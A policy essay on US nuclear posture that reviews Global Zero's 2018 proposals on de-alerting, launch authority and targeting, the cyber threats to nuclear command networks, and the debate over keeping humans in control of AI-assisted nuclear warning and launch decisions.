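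The argument from conventional strength is harder to make in Moscow. Blair and colleagues acknowledged that Russia relies on nuclear weapons to offset NATO's conventional superiority, and that accurate American conventional weapons increasingly threaten Russia's nuclear forces. Their plan would give these weapons a larger role. A Russian planner might take little comfort in an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first if conventional missiles could destroy some of the same targets. Blair and colleagues therefore wanted arms talks to cover conventional weapons and missile defenses too.

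### Who may order a launch

Blair and his colleagues wanted the president to keep the decision to retaliate but to have hours or days to make it, consulting senior advisers and Congress if circumstances allowed. They also wanted the Pentagon to make sure that a nuclear order could come only from the president, and to strengthen the command system so that no future president would need to delegate that power to officers.

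Blair and colleagues saw little protection in officers' duty to disobey illegal orders. Launch crews check whether an order is authentic but have no way to judge whether it is lawful. Orders go to the forces from a Pentagon war room run by a colonel or one-star general, so the most senior commanders might not get a chance to object. Blair and colleagues proposed routing every order through a senior commander, but warned that relying on disobedience would be foolish and erode civilian control of the military.

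Perkovich and Vaddi describe another way to gain time, proposed by James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A president who received warning of an attack could send a preplanned order with a built-in delay, then cancel or adjust it if the warning proved false. This is safer than an immediate launch, but it could fail if the president died or lost contact before cancelling the order. Blair's plan would involve no such order, because the president would wait before deciding.

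Global Zero later supported the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would forbid a president to launch a nuclear first strike without prior authorization from Congress. Senator Edward Markey's office (2023) listed Global Zero among the supporters in April 2023, when it announced that Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had reintroduced the bill.

The bill fits the 2018 review fairly well because it restricts first strikes, while the review defends sole authority for retaliation. A president could still respond to a nuclear attack on their own authority. The bill is weaker than a no-first-use policy in that Congress could authorize a first strike, but it is harder to undo, since a president can reverse a declared policy but needs Congress to repeal a law.

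The bill's weak point is enforcement. If a president ordered a first strike without authorization, someone in the chain of command would have to recognize the order as illegal and refuse it, a safeguard that Blair and colleagues had called undependable. Markey's office cited an allegation that a drunk Richard Nixon ordered a nuclear strike in 1969, after North Korea shot down an American plane, and that subordinates disregarded him. If the story is true, it shows that refusal can work, but that it depends heavily on who receives the order. De-alerting directly addresses the danger of a launch on a false alarm, which the bill would probably not prevent because the president would believe that the enemy had already attacked.

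### Critics and replies

Defense consultant Peter Huessy attacked the review in an article for the Gatestone Institute, objecting mainly that the United States would give up more than two-thirds of its deterrent unilaterally. Blair and colleagues wanted equal Russian cuts but did not make the American cut to about 650 deployed warheads conditional on them. They argued that the size of a force meant only for retaliation should depend on what it must threaten, not on Russia's total. Only a further cut to 300 would require other countries to cap their arsenals. They also expected that removing 450 American silos and 45 launch centers would take away Russia's main reason for building large multi-warhead missiles. This might have led Russia to reduce its forces, but the plan did not depend on it.

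Huessy makes a better, more technical point about the submarines' missiles. Blair's plan would load each with eight warheads, the maximum, from the start. The United States could then no longer respond to a Russian buildup by adding warheads, as it can with today's half-loaded missiles. Huessy added that full loads shorten the missiles' range, which limits where the submarines can hide. Blair and colleagues put the range with eight of the lighter warheads at 6,000 miles, enough for a submarine to reach virtually any target soon after leaving port. Using the heavier warheads would require smaller loads or more submarines at sea.

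Relying on one type of delivery system creates a further risk. If an enemy sank one of the three submarines at sea, the remaining 256 warheads would be too few to cover all 312 aimpoints, although they would still exceed the 246 aimpoints in Russia. A warhead defect could do more damage than such an attack. Blair and colleagues calculated that if the most numerous submarine warhead failed, the fleet would have only the other type and would be 253 warheads short of 640.

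Blair and colleagues proposed the 40 reserve bombers as the answer to both problems. Crews would need at least 12 hours to load nuclear weapons onto the bombers and one or two days to prepare the whole fleet. The reserve would still work well if the Navy discovered a fault in peacetime, but it would be of little use if an enemy secretly learned to find submarines and destroyed them and the bomber bases together. Blair and colleagues therefore suggested keeping some bombers on alert if intelligence agencies judged such a breakthrough plausible. The United States would then again have nuclear forces that had to take off on warning, although bombers, unlike missiles, can be recalled.

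China's buildup has made the review outdated, as it did the 2012 plan. Blair and colleagues also expected China to stay at or below about 300 weapons, but it had more than twice that many by 2024. A commission that Creedon chaired concluded in 2023 that forces able to deter Russia might not be enough to deter China at the same time. Vaddi, by then a White House official, said in 2024 that the United States might need more deployed warheads. In a 2026 Atlantic Council report, Matthew Kroenig and Jonathan Rosenstein recommend loading more warheads onto existing missiles as soon as New START expires. They also want to keep counterforce targeting, the option of first use, and a balanced mix of land, sea and air forces.

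The bad forecast weakens Blair's diplomatic plan more than his reasoning. His list of 445 aimpoints already covered Russia, China and North Korea at once, and new Chinese silos would not lengthen it because it excludes nuclear forces. More missiles also would not help China find submarines at sea. But Blair had hoped to persuade every nuclear-armed state to accept a cap of 300, partly because all except the United States and Russia were already at or below it. China would now have to dismantle about half its arsenal to comply.

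Kroenig and Rosenstein's case therefore depends on whether counterforce is worth keeping. They argue that authoritarian rulers value their nuclear forces and their hold on power more than their people, and cite Putin's willingness to accept massive casualties in Ukraine. They also hope that destroying enemy missiles would limit damage to the United States. Blair's list kept the leadership targets, so it would still threaten a ruler's hold on power. His estimate of about 100 surviving Russian warheads is a serious problem for damage limitation against Russia. He expected counterforce to do somewhat better against China, but still to leave at least a dozen American cities exposed.

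Geoff Wilson, Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz made a case closer to Blair's in the Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon* (2025). They want nuclear weapons to serve only to deter, and recommend concentrating on submarines that can survive a first strike. They distinguish deterrence, which needs enough surviving weapons to make an attack irrational, from superiority, which requires being able to overpower an opponent and so keeps an arms race going. They also cite the cost of replacing the whole arsenal, at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, and the heavy overruns on the new land-based missile that Blair had wanted to cancel.

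Blair's plan is most troubling where its targets are near cities. Many silos are remote, but the Kremlin, banks, power plants and many refineries are in or near metropolitan areas. Kroenig and Rosenstein defended counterforce partly because it does not deliberately target population centers. Blair and colleagues replied that the existing plan also targets leadership and industry, and that a counterforce attack would probably kill millions anyway, because destroying hardened sites requires ground-level explosions that spread fallout. They wanted the president to be able to withhold nuclear strikes near cities and instead begin with remote command bunkers or use only conventional and cyber weapons.

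The alternative posture review conceded that neither strategy was clearly easier to defend under the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and requires that harm to them be proportionate. It argued for its own strategy because that would use fewer weapons and make war less likely. But the strategy also relied on the prospect of "the annihilation of scores of cities" to deter any rational leader, while giving the president ways to avoid carrying it out. Blair's smaller force would reduce the pressure to fire quickly, but it would still deter largely through a threat that might be illegal to carry out.

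## Cyberattack, AI and human control of launch, 2017 to 2026

Global Zero's published work on new technology was mainly about cyberattack. Blair (2017) warned in the *New York Times* article *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* that hackers might be able to disable American missiles, corrupt the data that would reveal an attack, or cause a launch.

His main example came from 2010, when launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for almost an hour. They could not have carried out a launch order from the president or seen whether someone else was trying to fire the missiles. The Air Force traced the failure to a badly installed circuit card, but President Obama still had investigators look for similar weaknesses. They found that hackers could have used internet connections at the silos to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks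 to repair, according to *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, the reprint in Gulf News.

Military officials had also told Blair that the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s that outsiders could have taken control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order until a second source had confirmed it.

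Blair described these weaknesses but no case in which an intruder had come close to launching a missile. He wrote "We don't know" about whether a foreign agent could fire one country's missiles at another. The lack of a known attack is not very reassuring, because nobody had noticed the Minuteman flaw for years.

### Four threats to the command network

In the 2018 review, Blair and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to prioritize repairing the command network over replacing the weapons. Part of the computer system linking Minuteman crews to their missiles dated from the late 1950s. They identified four growing threats and suggested ways to reduce them.

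| Threat | What it could do | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite weapons | Jam or destroy the satellites that detect missiles and carry launch orders | Cheap, redundant satellites made from commercial parts; replacements launched from submarines |
| Cyberattack | Corrupt or delete warning data, for instance through malware in purchased components | Better screening of commercial products; tighter control of suppliers |
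| Close-in strikes | Hit Washington with nuclear cruise missiles from a Russian submarine near the East Coast | A ban on such missiles, or limits on where they may operate |
| Maneuverable missiles | Change course in flight, so that crews cannot predict the target | Limits on weapons such as hypersonic glide vehicles |

Cyberattack stands out because it could make a government believe it was under attack when nobody had fired anything. American warning crews rely for their three-minute assessment on a database of how many missiles are coming and where they are heading. If an intruder altered the database, the crews could follow every later step correctly and still give the president false information. In a 2017 article, Blair put the president's time to respond at three to six minutes, which is less than the 10-minute maximum he gave elsewhere that year and too short to investigate the software.

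A false order would bypass the president. A Minuteman missile fires when it receives a short stream of computer code, and a valid code would work even if the sender were unauthorized. Blair and his co-authors thought an intruder might get in through the 30,000 miles of underground cable between the launch centers and the silos, or through the radio antennas that link the missiles to airborne launch centers. The intruder would still need a valid code, which is a serious obstacle, but an insider could help overcome it.

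De-alerting would reduce both dangers even if no one found the flaw in the software. A launch code cannot ignite a Minuteman whose safety switch is off, and a president with a day or more to decide can find out whether the reported warheads landed. The review therefore proposed ending launch on warning and strengthening the network, which would make it safer for a president to wait.

Blair and his co-authors also wanted every country that launches missiles to announce its launches in advance, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1988. By 2018, so many more countries and companies were launching rockets that early-warning crews had to examine a launch or similar event every day. Even the closest calls of the Cold War had not reached the president, but in the decade before the review, officers notified presidents of an ambiguous threat several times. Advance notice would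 help only if it reached the right people. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews.

Blair's advice on cyberattack is hard to reconcile with his war plan. In 2017 he wanted rival governments to agree to stay out of one another's nuclear networks, and he warned that American hacking might weaken another country's safeguards against an unauthorized launch. A year later, the review relied on cyber and conventional weapons to cover 30 percent of its targets. It also recommended using cyberattacks early in a conflict to disrupt an enemy's command and communications facilities. The plan would have spared nuclear forces, but a Russian officer who found an intruder in the leadership's communications could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to block a nuclear order.

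### Global Zero's record on AI, and its closure

Global Zero does not appear to have published anything substantial on AI. The 2018 review's chapters on the command network and prompt launch did not discuss whether software should assess a warning or recommend a response. The review warned that Russia's nuclear-powered "autonomous torpedoes" could travel from northern Russia to the waters near Washington and destroy the American leadership, but it did not discuss how much these weapons could do without human control.

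The campaign's later work was on other subjects. According to Johnson's *Critical Mass is Back*, its activities in 2022 included a report on the economic effects of land-based missiles and a working paper for supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2023, Global Zero issued press releases on Russian nuclear threats, American submarine deployments to South Korea and a statement by the G7. Another abolitionist group, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, has since called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

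Blair died unexpectedly in 2020. The MacArthur Foundation then decided to phase out its nuclear policy grants, which made up more than half of the field's funding. According to Global Zero's *Consolidation and Redesign*, the campaign spent much of 2021 rethinking its structure with people from 25 partner organizations and funders. It then merged with Beyond the Bomb, a grassroots campaign against nuclear war. The combined staff wanted to rely less on expert policy debates and more on organizing, lobbying and alliances with other social movements. They hoped better results would attract new donors.

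Global Zero suspended operations at the end of 2023, citing a year of "financial uncertainty and stress". It asked for donations to keep its analysis available and said it would look for ways to revive the work.

Jon Wolfsthal, who had directed the Nuclear Crisis Group and advised Global Zero, became director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and advocacy group (FAS, *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*). In February 2025 his program brought nuclear and AI specialists together to discuss AI's role in nuclear command (FAS, *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication*, 2025). He had left by March 2026, when FAS thanked him as a former director in a follow-up report (FAS, 2026). He made his comments on AI while at FAS, and they do not represent a Global Zero position.

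### Keeping the decision human

In its 2022 posture review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person would take each action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice a president receives.

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two other House members introduced a bill to forbid using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. It was separate from the first-use bill that Global Zero supported. The bill did not become law, but Congress said in the annual defense act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This statement is weaker than the bill,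 which would have prohibited the spending.

The Pentagon also has a general directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but allows a senior official to waive restrictions. Wolfsthal said the directive did not yet apply specifically to nuclear weapons, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*.

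Britain and France had also declared that only humans would decide on nuclear use, and in May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to do the same, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia was not a party to the agreement. Shanahan (2025) cited the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch.

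The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

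Bessent's formula covers far more than the 2024 agreement because it applies to conventional operations and does not mention nuclear weapons. It also requires less, since a person could be "involved" by approving a recommendation without having time to examine it. Neither government has explained how the new agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

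The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) proposes that security agreements next turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Navy's rule that a second source must confirm an unexpected launch order is a good example. Officers can follow it and inspectors can check whether they do, whereas a promise of human involvement gives inspectors very little to check.

A few strategists want to give up human control in some circumstances. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz warned in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that automation could also make aggressive threats more believable. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war should NATO intervene, NATO might doubt that a Russian leader would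 carry out a suicidal threat, but it might take the threat more seriously if an automatic system controlled the launch.

A dead hand would address the same fear that led Cold War presidents to delegate launch authority to officers. Blair wanted to remove that fear by making the president, potential successors and their communications more likely to survive. This would also remove much of the case for automatic retaliation, although Blair was writing about delegation to officers, not machines.

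### What the human sees

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says he decided this partly because he knew the system was new and untested, and adds that he had only one alarm to consider and enough time to doubt it.

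Parke (2023), writing as head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, asked whether Petrov would have made the same decision if AI had been involved. There is no way to know, but Petrov's doubts depended on understanding where the warning came from and why it might be wrong. An officer looking at an AI system's summary of data from many sensors might understand neither. People also tend to trust automated advice too much and miss problems the system has not flagged, which is known as automation bias.

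*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report of a near miss during the war with Iran. The US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship that it thought was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, but an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

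It is not clear how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light, so the case is weak evidence about any particular system. It is better evidence about Bessent's standard, which it would have met because a human wrote the report and humans prepared the operation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

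AI could also affect the later steps. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the concern that faster warfare will leave less time for judgment, and that commanders will choose from computer-generated menus that omit more creative options. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, added that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. These dangers could occur together if a system gave a president more reports to consider while leaving out some of the real options.

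Wolfsthal's main concern was closer to Blair's. He told PC Gamer that automating parts of the nuclear system could create vulnerabilities for an adversary to exploit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* also lists exploitable software as a hazard, along with automation bias, false output from AI models and the possible erosion of second-strike forces. If AI helped an enemy find its submarines, for example, a government might be less willing to wait out a doubtful warning.

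### Whether AI could buy time

AI might also prevent some of the false alarms that worried Blair. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described several ways it could do so. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

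That last use would probably have helped with the faulty chip behind the June 1980 alarm. It would have helped less in 1995, because Russian radar had detected a real rocket and the crews needed to know its purpose. Agahi similarly argued that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that deciding whether it is a threat requires political and military context the system may lack. Developers also have no record of a real nuclear missile attack, so they must rely on peacetime launches and simulations.

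Any filter must also balance false alarms against missed attacks. A government that plans to launch on warning would be reluctant to miss even one attack, so it would have reason to let doubtful alarms through. If it were prepared to wait and retaliate later, it could safely demand stronger evidence. The same software might therefore prevent more false alarms under Blair's posture than under the existing one.

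It is uncertain how far militaries will go in using AI for nuclear command. In the *PONI Live Debate* at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Sarah Mineiro and Paul Scharre debated whether the United States should rely more on AI for nuclear decision-making. The case for greater reliance was that AI suits almost every part of nuclear command except the automated release of weapons. But a mistaken maintenance forecast is usually much easier to correct than a mistaken attack warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identified possible benefits in maintenance and operational planning, but included meaningful human control among five principles for using AI responsibly.

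Some think the concern is exaggerated. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to give up control over a launch. The argument is persuasive on launch authority. Several former heads of US Strategic Command also insisted on keeping a human in the loop, according to a July 2026 discussion on Lawfare. But the same discussion described AI spreading into threat identification and decision support, where it could influence a leader who still has sole authority.

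Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the hope that AI in early warning and intelligence could allow more time for a decision and so greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. AI could do this by finishing the analysis sooner, but only if the government gave the president the minutes saved. The Pentagon wants AI to provide a "decision advantage", which in a war can mean acting before the enemy does. If both sides used the extra minutes to act sooner, neither president would have longer to think.
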